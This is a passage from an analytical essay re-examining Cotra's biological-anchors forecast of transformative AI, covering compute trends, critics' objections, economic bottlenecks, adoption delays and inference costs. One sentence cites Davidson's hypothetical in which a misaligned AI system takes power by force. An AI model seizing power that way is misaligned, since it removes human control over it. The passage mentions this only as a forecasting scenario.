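| Epoch AI's observed trend | 10.7-fold | 1.0 year |

The 3.6-fold figure in the third row does not match Cotra's doubling times. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. Cotra's longest and shortest halving times for algorithms give yearly growth of about 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold, and Davidson's original model assumed about 2.5-fold. Even Cotra's initial 16-month halving time, before she adjusted it, gives only 3.1-fold. The retrospective also uses 3.6 for the observed yearly growth in physical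 compute, so the figure may be a slip. If it is, the forecast missed by more than the retrospective implies, since effective compute grew more than four times as fast each year as Cotra expected.

The 2.6-year delay also applies only while all three trends continue. Once algorithms and spending reach Cotra's ceilings, nearly all further progress comes from falling chip prices, and an extra order of magnitude takes about 7.5 years. An error in the definition would therefore have moved her later dates much more than her earlier ones.

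Epoch AI suspects that a somewhat different definition would have led to the same anchors. This is plausible for the list of anchors, since a child's brain and the history of evolution are obvious comparisons for almost any very capable AI. It is less plausible for the weights on those anchors and for the size of the model.

Cotra subtracted at most one order of magnitude for size, because a transformative model could be less capable than a person. But she ties the number of parameters to F, so a model with a tenth of the computation per subjective second also has a tenth of the parameters and needs less data. Its training compute falls by 1.8 orders of magnitude in the three anchors that scale up existing neural networks. It falls by only one in the genome anchor, where the number of parameters is fixed, and does not change in the lifetime and evolution anchors. A drop of 1.8 orders of magnitude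 brings the date forward by nearly five years at Cotra's rates, and brings it forward by less than two at the observed rate.

The horizon matters more, because the need for a long one depends on what the model has to be able to do. Cotra expected short-horizon training to produce valuable systems, but doubted that it would be enough for a tenfold speedup in growth. With a lower threshold, she would have put more weight on the short-horizon anchor, whose median becomes affordable about eight years before the medium-horizon one and nearly 30 years before the long-horizon one. The definition could therefore have shifted the forecast by a decade or more, even with the same six anchors.

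If growth continued at the observed rate and none of the ceilings applied, it would take only about seven years to cross the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

### How the forecast fared

By 2026 a median of 2050 looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's data show about 200 per cent.

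Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The studies she used found that the computation needed for narrow tasks halved every 13 to 36 months. She assumed longer halving times for a transformative model because researchers can work directly on an existing benchmark but could not measure progress on a model that did not yet exist. This adjustment went in the wrong direction, since algorithms at the frontier have improved faster than those studies suggested.

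The retrospective credits Cotra with coming close on spending and chip prices. She did come close on the size of the largest runs in 2025, but physical compute has also grown much faster than her trend since then, at 3.6-fold a year against 1.87-fold. This is partly because companies have been training their largest models for longer, which she left out. Measured in orders of magnitude, faster algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the gap between her growth rate and the observed one, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

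In 2025, John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030, compared with about 2040 in the original. Epoch AI's growth rates, to which Astral Codex Ten attributes the change, moved the date only to late 2034 on their own. The rest of the change came from lowering the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox lowered it because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. That estimate is much harder to check than a growth rate, as Crox admitted.

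Cotra's framework also gives a date near 2030 if only the growth rates change. Suppose that a project in 2025 could afford 4 × 10^26 FLOP, as she expected, and that algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020. Effective compute in 2025 would then be about 10^29 FLOP, which is 5.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the gap closes in a little over five years. The calculation is crude, since it puts no ceilings on growth and treats one anchor's median as certain. Still, it suggests that the definition and the anchors did not make the forecast late.

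### Objections to the method

*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the dispute, recounts that Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. He objected to the training "what if", the claim that enough computation would have produced a transformative model with 2020 methods. He expected researchers to reach such AI by finding a new paradigm, so he thought the computation needed with 2020 methods was no guide to when they would succeed. The review compares this to the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, a change that no adjustment for the efficiency of 1900 methods would have predicted.

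As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten saw no shift to a new paradigm. The largest change since the report was that, around 2024, models began to improve their answers by doing more computation when they are used. According to the retrospective, this was too small a change to upset a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but it was too late mostly for a reason that fits within Cotra's framework. His argument did not depend entirely on a new paradigm, however. If deep learning succeeded quickly, AI would arrive before Cotra's date, and if it was going to take until the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find something better before then.

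The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper, somebody can eventually afford even the computation needed to rerun evolution, so the detailed work on anchors adds little. He also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little research. Astral Codex Ten replied that continued progress in chips is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth.

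Given Cotra's ceilings, nostalgebraist's point is stronger than that reply suggests. If the price of computation had stayed at its 2025 level, the medium-horizon median would still have been unaffordable in 2100, because the gap left after the full improvement in algorithms is 4.9 orders of magnitude and spending would have grown by only about 3.3. So about half of the forecast's probability depended on chips getting cheaper. The aside about algorithms turned out to matter more, because algorithms improved so quickly that the limits of chip-making have not yet had much chance to matter.

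Karnofsky accepted many of these criticisms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought it almost certain that nobody would develop transformative AI in the way the calculation supposes. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and producing data, until some combination of them automated enough science to be transformative, with no single "master run". He also agreed that the calculation leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He said that Cotra's framework does not try to find the most likely date of transformative AI by including every major influence on it, as a climate model does for temperature.

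In his view, it could limit the range of reasonable opinions. He expected that by about 2060 a project would be able to afford training runs for models ten times the size of a brain on tasks with very long horizons, and that researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the probability at 50 per cent, and could sympathise with anything from 25 to 75. He put it at two in three by 2100 and at least 10 per cent by 2036, and had little sympathy for anyone who went above 50 per cent for 2036.

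Yudkowsky's objection doesn't undermine this as a limit on how late transformative AI is likely to be, since a new paradigm would bring the date forward. Nostalgebraist's objection is more serious here, because a stall in chip progress would push the date back. But this limit is little help in estimating how soon transformative AI might come, and Karnofsky relied on the sizes of the training runs and Cotra's slow growth rates for that. His reluctance to put the probability above 50 per cent by 2036 now looks too cautious, since Cotra's own middle anchor gives a date around 2030 at the growth rates Epoch AI has measured.

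## What the definition assumes about deployment

Even if somebody can afford to train a transformative model by about 2030, the world changes only if people put it to work. Cotra's definition handles this with the condition that many copies of the model are running. For that to happen, firms have to want the copies and trust them with real work. Laws, licences and contracts have to permit it. Managers have to rearrange jobs so that a program can do its share, and the people it replaces have to find something else to do. The machines, buildings and manual work that the copies cannot supply must not hold growth back either. (The copies must also be cheap enough to run.)

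Slow adoption or strict rules would delay the model's economic impact. A shortage of physical inputs is a bigger problem for Cotra's claim, because growth might then fall short of her threshold even if every firm adopted the model at once.

### Whether a virtual worker would be enough

Cotra thought that a virtual remote worker would be enough to reach her threshold of about 32 per cent growth a year. Such a worker can design a house and order the bricks but cannot lay them. If total output depends on tasks that AI cannot do, those tasks become bottlenecks unless the people who do them can produce much more.

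Suppose 100 people do ten equally important tasks, ten people to a task, and AI takes over five of them. The 50 people it replaces move to the other five tasks, which now have 20 people each. If the AI at least doubles output on its own tasks, the economy can produce twice as much of everything. After that, running more copies of the AI adds output only on the five automated tasks. If every product needed all ten tasks in fixed proportions, the extra output would be useless and the economy would stay at double its old size. If plentiful tasks can partly make up for scarce ones, the economy grows further, but each additional copy adds less.

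Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed that unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output another fourfold, to eight times its original level. When AI automates a fraction x of the tasks, his formula puts the total gain between these two values:

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

Automating 20 per cent of tasks raises output to between 1.25 and about 2 times its old level, and automating 75 per cent raises it to between 4 and 64 times. The lower value in each range is the gain from people concentrating on the remaining tasks. The upper value, which is the lower value cubed, adds the gain from unlimited copies of the AI. The exponent of 3 depends on how well tasks can replace one another, and Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence for it.

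This example leaves out capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Davidson's full model gives capital a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he found that if capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labour grows without limit, output rises only about fourfold. The same strength of bottleneck gives that figure if capital does half of all tasks, as he assumed for the world economy, because output can then rise to at most (1/0.5)^2 = 4 times its old level. His summary gives about sixfold for what looks like the same case and calls it a "wild guess", so only the rough size of the number is informative.

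A fourfold rise is two doublings, which would take five years at Cotra's threshold rate. So the ceiling allows a burst of the growth she described. But she also required growth to keep accelerating, and capital or technology has to grow as well for that to happen.

Capital would probably grow, because a richer economy can invest more. Suppose capital is worth three and a half years of output, 5 per cent of it wears out each year, and people invest a quarter of output. Capital then grows by about 2 per cent a year. If output quadruples and the investment rate stays the same, capital grows by about 24 per cent a year. With unlimited cognitive labour, output would keep pace with capital, so the economy would grow about eight times as fast as the world economy does now, even without new technology. That is slightly below Cotra's threshold.

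The calculation depends on machines doing all the physical work, as they do in Davidson's model. Davidson also counts the thinking in manual jobs as cognitive labour, such as a plumber's decisions about what to do next. Cotra's virtual worker leaves manual jobs to people, whose supply can't be increased by manufacturing.

### Automating only remote work

Epoch AI has estimated what would happen if AI automated only remote work, which is close to what Cotra pictured. It used GPT-4o to label every task in a large US database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. It treated automation as a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in the number of remote workers, or tens of billions of AI copies, and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to other tasks.

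The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. If it is below 1, the automated work becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. Farming, for example, once accounted for most of the output of many countries and now makes up 1 to 2 per cent of the US economy. If the elasticity is above 1, the automated work becomes a larger part of the economy, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

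The US economy roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5, which Epoch AI considers pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Spread over a decade, these gains amount to growth of more than 7 per cent and more than 25 per cent a year respectively. Cotra's threshold rate would make the economy 16 times larger in a decade. The low estimate falls far short of that, and the high one is roughly in line with it if the change takes only ten years, which Epoch AI assumed for illustration.

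Epoch AI thinks the high estimate is more likely, mainly because of the pandemic. In 2020 roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting its formula to such data gave an elasticity of about 13, which Epoch AI warned was very uncertain. Studies of how well skilled and unskilled workers replace each other mostly give between 1 and 3, and perhaps 4 after a correction for publication bias.

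The pandemic is weak evidence for a change this large. The number of remote workers rose several-fold at most, while Epoch AI's scenario multiplies it by at least 100. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were also the easiest to move, and nurses, builders and warehouse staff kept going to work. Extra remote work may replace some in-person work at first, but those opportunities run out, and computer work may not be able to replace what remains. For an increase of this size, an elasticity below 1 seems at least as plausible as one of 10.

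### When machines can make more machines

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) set out the general conditions for such growth. They found that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth speeds up dramatically once machines can replace labour in production well enough that a shortage of workers no longer limits how many more machines can be made. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes this possible, so their definition already assumes an answer to the question Cotra's claim leaves open.

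Their treatment of natural resources shows how much growth depends on the work that AI cannot do. In their model, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by the share of output that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today those inputs are mainly labour and land, which receive about 67 per cent of output. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the population is constant, the economy can grow by about 1.5 per cent a year. If machines did all the work, the only such input would be land, with a share of about 5 per cent, and the same technological progress would let the economy grow by about 20 per cent a year.

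If AI does all the remote work and people still earn a quarter of output for other work, the inputs that nobody can accumulate receive about 30 per cent of output, and growth is a little over 3 per cent a year. On this calculation, the virtual worker roughly doubles the growth rate, and most of the tenfold increase comes from automating the other work.

Cotra, however, was counting on virtual workers to speed up technology through research. Trammell and Korinek found that the effect of automating research alone is much harder to predict than the effect of automating production. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and the usual estimate of how quickly this happens implies that automated research would make long-run growth only about one and a half times as fast. Growth could be rapid for a while as AI researchers joined human ones, before settling at that rate. If AI software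 were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world.

There are also reasons to expect more. The usual estimate is an average for the whole economy, and research on chips and software seems to have been far more productive. If those fields drive progress once research is automated, growth could keep accelerating. But many experiments have to be run one after another, and firms may invest less in an invention if they expect a better one to replace it soon.

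I think the strongest argument for Cotra's claim is that virtual researchers could design the robots that do the remaining work.

 

Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that a speedup would fade if research stayed the only automated activity, but may last in practice because it brings full automation closer. A virtual worker could then be sufficient indirectly, given enough time to design and test robots and build them in large numbers.

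### The 2026 scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030. It assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and no rapid progress in robotics, and attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
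|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often workers or firms use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving each time | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but is only about half of Cotra's threshold rate. Research adds very little to this growth because it still depends on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to accumulate. By 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this as probably a lower bound, because they left out some ways in which research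 and automation could reinforce each other.

Even the extreme scenario assumes much less than a complete virtual worker. If AI did all cognitive work in the same model, with the same cost saving and every displaced person in a new job, output would be about 2.4 times what it would be without AI, or five to six times if the AI labour were free. Both results also require several times as much capital. So with an elasticity of 0.5, a virtual worker that only takes over existing office jobs produces a large one-off gain, and sustained growth at Cotra's rate has to come from research or robots.

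### The gap between the model and its impact

A transformative model could exist for years before its effects appeared in the economy. Cotra's test of the model's impact and her calculation of when somebody could afford to train it both leave out the time firms need to adopt it. Her median date for transformative AI was slightly earlier than the one she calculated for an affordable training run, so on balance she added no time for adoption.

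Delays in adoption mattered less when effective compute seemed likely to grow slowly. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, a five-year delay moves the date of the impact as much as an error of about five orders of magnitude in the estimated training requirement.

Davidson separates the speed at which AI's capabilities improve from the speed at which its effects on the world grow. He thinks the second probably matters more but is harder to forecast. His model assumes that firms automate a task as soon as they can, although he counts a task as automatable only if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year. He lists regulation, resistance from incumbents and the effort of fitting AI into a workflow as possible causes of delay.

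The workflow problem could be substantial. Epoch AI found that people could do all five of the most important tasks remotely in only about 13 per cent of occupations. In the others, an employer would have to split jobs between a program and a person. The gains also depend on displaced people finding other work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. In the same model, output would be roughly 43 per cent above its level without AI if there were no frictions in finding new work, compared with 32 per cent with them.

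However, Davidson suggests that delays may shrink as AI improves. This is especially plausible for a virtual worker, because an employer could brief it much like a new colleague, whereas a tool that does a fifth of somebody's job forces the employer to redesign the job around it.

Which date matters depends on what the forecast is for. People planning for unemployment or tax revenue need the date of the impact, while people worried about dangerous AI may need the earlier date, because Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. In his extreme example, regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system takes power by force.

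### Whether regulation decides the date

A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that regulation could matter more than anything in her model. Transformative AI would have to take over many decisions from people, and the commenter doubted that voters, officials and ethics committees would let this happen. Cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers spread with few rules at first, but governments tightly control nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering, and many engineers refuse to work on them.

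The commenter also disputed the idea that nobody could slow AI down. If progress requires enormous amounts of computation, as Cotra's framework assumes, it also requires chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to find. Governments had just shown in 2020 how quickly they could restrict ordinary life. The commenter took seriously the argument that countries would race to be first, but pointed out that Bertrand Russell had been too pessimistic in expecting nuclear weapons to spread unless there was a world government.

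The reply is that Cotra's forecast is conditional. She had stated in her report that she did not model outside events that might stop the normal progress of AI research. The commenter accepted that a conditional forecast is not misleading if it is labelled as one, but added that if regulation caused a 20-year delay, every such forecast would look bad in hindsight for omitting one of the most important factors.

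The condition supports the estimate of when a training run becomes affordable more than the estimate of when the impact arrives. A ban on large training runs or a limit on chip production would be the kind of halt that Cotra set aside. Rules on who may prescribe medicine, sign off a building or approve a loan would not stop research, but they could keep a finished model out of much of the economy for years. A forecast that assumes normal research progress does not account for such rules.

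### Why current figures do not settle the "if"

Economists still see little effect of AI on the economy, probably too little to test the claim. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the US labour market as relatively muted, although the use of AI has grown quickly. They put US growth without AI at about 2 per cent a year, and world growth was just under 3 per cent when Cotra set her threshold of 32 per cent.

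This is weak evidence because AI adoption was still low. In mid-2026 AI affected about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and workers or firms used it about 10 per cent of the time for those tasks, which comes to 1.4 per cent of all work. If each use saved 26 to 36 per cent of the cost, AI had raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, about as much as the US economy normally grows in two months.

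Both adoption figures also measure use. The 14 per cent comes from records of the work tasks people do with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and the 10 per cent from a Census Bureau survey of firms. A model that met Cotra's definition but was never deployed would not change either figure. Growth statistics would also leave out most of what people do with AI at home, which lies largely outside GDP.

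Korinek and colleagues suggest that the muted data could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. All three of their scenarios start from the same 14 and 10 per cent in mid-2026, and almost all of their divergence comes after 2027.

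## What the definition assumes about running cost

Every copy of a transformative model needs chips to run on. A firm will use copies only if an hour of their work costs less than it is worth, and the supply of chips limits how many can work at once. Cotra imagined a virtual worker about as cheap as a person, but she forecasts only the date of the training run and does not check what the model would cost to run.

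### The price of an hour's work

At Cotra's estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, an hour of work at a human pace takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the hour would have cost about $360. In 2022 she concluded that her 2020 figure was too low by three separate factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, or a little over nine in total, which reduces the cost to about $38. Cotra gives neither price; both come from dividing the model's computation by her figures for FLOP per dollar.

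In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson put the price of renting an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, at about $1 an hour. Ten of them match his figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, for $10 an hour. Cotra's model needs ten times as much compute to run, so it would cost $100 an hour on the same chips.

A professional who earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $50 an hour, before benefits and office space. The model costs about seven times as much under Cotra's original figure of $360 an hour, twice as much under Davidson's chip price, and somewhat less under Cotra's corrected figure. Cotra's test of the model's impact is set in the economy of 2020. At $360 an hour, firms would have used the model only for their best-paid work and the economy would not have doubled within a few years, so the model passes the test only if it is cheap to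 run.

By the time anybody could train the model, however, it would probably be cheap to run. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra expected, the cost of running the model for an hour falls from $360 to about $50 in 2027 and about 5 cents in 2052, her median date for an affordable training run. Davidson left out the price of running AI for a similar reason. He thought computation was already so cheap that AI able to do a task would do it for less than a person would.

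### How many copies the training chips could run

Suppose a project trains a model with 10^32 FLOP, Epoch AI's rounded figure for the short-horizon anchor. (Cotra's own median was about 10^31.) Chips that do this in a year perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second. Each copy of the model needs 10^16 FLOP per second to keep pace with a person, so once training ends the same chips could run about 300 million copies for a year. Working around the clock, these copies would be equivalent to more than a billion people in full-time jobs.

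The number of copies is so large because training requires far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. In Cotra's formula, dividing training compute by the model's size leaves only the amount of that experience. The chips that trained a model for 300 million subjective years can therefore run 300 million copies of it for a year.

The cost of running the model also depends on the size of the training run. If $100 billion buys 10^32 FLOP, a dollar buys 10^21 FLOP, and an hour of the model's work costs less than 4 cents. The table repeats the calculation for other training requirements, assuming 2020 algorithms and a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

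| Training compute (FLOP) | Anchor with a median near this | Copies the same chips could run for a year | Price of an hour if the training run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | Lifetime | 32,000 | $360 |
| 10^31 | Short horizon (Cotra) | 32 million | 36 cents |
| 10^32 | Short horizon (Epoch AI) | 320 million | 3.6 cents |
| 3 × 10^34 | Medium horizon | 95 billion | About a hundredth of a cent |

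For the anchors that receive most of Cotra's weight, a project that can afford the training run can also afford to run an enormous workforce of copies, which is a good reason to forecast only the training run. The lifetime anchor is the exception. If training took only 10^28 FLOP, somebody might be able to pay for it while each copy still cost more to run than a professional costs to hire, and the chips would run too few copies to change the world economy.

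Demand could also raise the price. Davidson noted that if AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, firms would compete for chips and push their price back up. The supply of chips would then be the main limit on how many copies could run, at least until factories caught up with demand.

### When better algorithms cut only one of the costs

The table holds algorithms at their 2020 level. If better algorithms cut the training requirement by the full 100-fold that Cotra allowed for the short-horizon anchor, and cut the compute needed to run the model by the same factor, the number of copies does not change. The chips that train a model with 10^30 FLOP can still run about 300 million copies at 10^14 FLOP per subjective second. If only the training requirement falls, the chips can run 3 million copies, and if the training run costs $100 billion, an hour of one copy's work costs $3.60. That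 is still far below a worker's wage, but 3 million workers would have a much smaller effect than 300 million.

Some improvements, such as a smaller network that performs as well, reduce the compute needed for both training and running. A method that shortens the effective horizon reduces the training data but doesn't change the compute needed to run the model. Cotra expected researchers to look for networks that do more arithmetic per parameter, because a network with fewer parameters needs less data. With her exponent of 0.8, cutting the parameters tenfold while keeping the arithmetic the same reduces training compute about sixfold but doesn't reduce running compute.

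Developers who expect heavy use have an incentive to do the opposite and spend more on training to save on running. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 1,200 times the amount that makes the best use of a given training budget. The extra training makes a small, cheap model better. The paper's own method also multiplies the training compute, in periodic offline phases, without slowing the model's answers.

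A developer planning to run hundreds of millions of copies for years would have good reason to train a smaller model on more data. The model would then take more FLOP to train than Cotra's formula gives, and fewer to run. The supply of useful training data limits how far developers can take this approach.

### Capability bought at run time

Cotra's calculation treats a model's ability as fixed once training ends. This was roughly true of the language models of 2020, but not of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Each step uses computation, and users can pay for more steps. If a model needs 50 subjective hours of reasoning for a job that takes a person one hour, the job costs 50 times as much as the earlier prices imply.

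When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated from the charts that using 100 times as much computation to run the model raised its score from about 20 per cent to about 80. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, raised it only from about 33 per cent to about 66. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses these estimates and cautions that OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes and that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. Even so, the same trained model could score about 20 per cent or about 80, depending on how much was spent running it.

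What a model can do depends on how much is spent on running it, and so does the amount of training it needs to reach a given ability. A model might be transformative at $1,000 an hour but fall well short at $10. The 2020 training requirement is therefore a curve, which falls as spending per hour of work rises.

As a rule of thumb, Ord (2025) suggested in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that each extra order of magnitude of running compute reduces the training compute needed by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. For the 10^32 FLOP model, 100 times as much running compute would reduce the training requirement by 1.4 orders of magnitude, to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. At Cotra's growth rates, a project could afford this smaller training run about three and a half years sooner. But each copy would use 10^18 FLOP per subjective second, and the chips that trained the model in a year could run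 only about 130,000 copies.

The rule is rough, and nobody has tested it on a model of this size. But it shows how the impact can come later than the training run. The delay is small for a forecast that spans decades, as Astral Codex Ten judged. The effect on the number of copies is much larger. 130,000 copies working day and night do the work of about half a million office staff, who could not double the world economy.

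Ord drew a similar conclusion about the first human-level AI systems. Earlier trends suggested that such systems would cost much less than human labour, so their owners could reinvest the profits in more chips and more copies. If developers reach that level mainly by spending more at run time, the first systems may cost more than the people they could replace. Governments and safety researchers might then be able to study them before they had much effect on the economy. Davidson had briefly allowed for the same possibility in 2023. He thought that if AI was very expensive when it first managed a valuable task, the more meaningful date was when automating the task became profitable.

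Running compute cannot fully replace training. Ord noted that many techniques for using more of it reach a plateau, although OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model without reaching one. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, extra running compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do up to a point, after which only a larger training run helps. The extra tasks are also expensive to automate at scale, because the additional compute has to be bought each time a task is done.

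The best split between training and running depends on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes systems that draw many candidate answers and select the best. It found that drawing more candidates beats adding training data when the selection method is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts. In its simplified model, developers should keep training for as long as training makes each further attempt more productive.

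Both results suggest that a developer could not cut training much if the model had to do the hardest tasks of a remote worker. But they concern repeated attempts, and a long chain of reasoning may behave differently. Ord expected extra reasoning to help most with tasks that take people a long time and tasks whose solutions are easy to check. He also pointed out that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on an easy question. A transformative model might therefore be expensive to run for research and cheap to run for customer service.

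### How long the extra cost lasts

The initial price of a new ability is usually a poor guide to its price a few years later. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low-effort setting needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Epoch AI calculated that the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

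Estimates of the general trend are higher. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured a 13-fold annual fall since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At these rates, a 100-fold premium for buying ability at run time disappears in two to three years.

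One reason for the fall is that developers can use running compute to train models. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing Go. A network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times per turn to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search, so that it could make the stronger move without searching, and repeated the process. Developers of language models similarly train small models on the reasoning that large ones produce.

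These falls are much faster than Cotra's trends imply. Under those trends, cheaper chips and better algorithms together would have made a given level of ability only about 1.7 times cheaper to run each year. Running costs also seem to have fallen faster than training costs, since Ord cites an estimate that training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gets about four times cheaper a year. If so, better algorithms have cut running costs more than training costs, which supports Cotra's assumption that copies will be cheap to run.

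Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, though. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size probably also can't do general work, however well they are trained.

Although a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, the best performance available gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more costly models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the same two trends, notes that reasoning models keep improving on many tasks as users spend more on them. A transformative model would be among the more expensive models to run when it first appeared.

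Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which the first AI to copy a complex piece of software does it for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A delay of two or three years would hardly have mattered in a forecast with a median of 2050, but it matters more in forecasts that put transformative AI around 2030.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

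The heaviest users already spend more on AI than a typical professional earns. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computation a day to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices, the prices outside customers pay. The increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day.

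Over an eight-hour day, $2,400 comes to $300 an hour, six times the wage of the $100,000 professional. That is close to the $360 price for Cotra's model only by coincidence. The OpenAI figure covers all the agents a researcher runs, including any that work overnight, so it doesn't show what one copy costs per hour. OpenAI also pays only what the computation costs it, which is presumably less than the list price, and it has unusually strong reasons to speed up its research.

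The figure does show that total spending need not fall when each unit of work gets cheaper. The price of a given level of performance was falling quickly in 2026, yet OpenAI's researchers used far more AI each month, as people tend to do when something gets better and cheaper.

This level of spending could not become widespread at 2026 prices. If each of the world's roughly 10 million researchers used $2,400 of AI on 250 days a year, it would cost $6 trillion, or about a fifth of the annual output of the United States. If prices fell tenfold, the cost would be $600 billion, provided that chipmakers could supply the extra chips and researchers did not use ten times as much AI.

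## One general model, and the lower bar of 2022

Cotra's estimates for the training run and the running costs both assume one general model, although the definition of transformative AI doesn't require one. Ten narrow systems that together made the economy grow ten times as fast would also count. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of how much the single model would have to do, which was her main reason for moving her median date a decade earlier.

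### One model or several

Cotra chose a single model because she wanted something concrete whose training cost she could estimate, and because a single model resembled the best systems of 2020. The date when such a model could be trained is also a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI. Epoch AI accepts that several models together might cause the transformation, but thinks a single model is arguably still a good proxy in that case.

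Several specialised models might bring about transformative AI sooner than one general model. Cotra's formula partly supports this. A model a tenth of the size needs about 63 times less compute to train, because it also needs less data, so ten of them would need about a sixth as much compute as the large one. That reduction brings the date forward by about two years at her growth rates, but by less than one year at the rates Epoch AI has since measured.

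The saving shrinks if the ten models must learn the same things. In Cotra's customer service example, much of the training goes into learning to produce sensible English, which a model needs for almost any office job. Ten specialists would each have to learn it, whereas developers could teach it once to a general model and then adapt that model to ten jobs.

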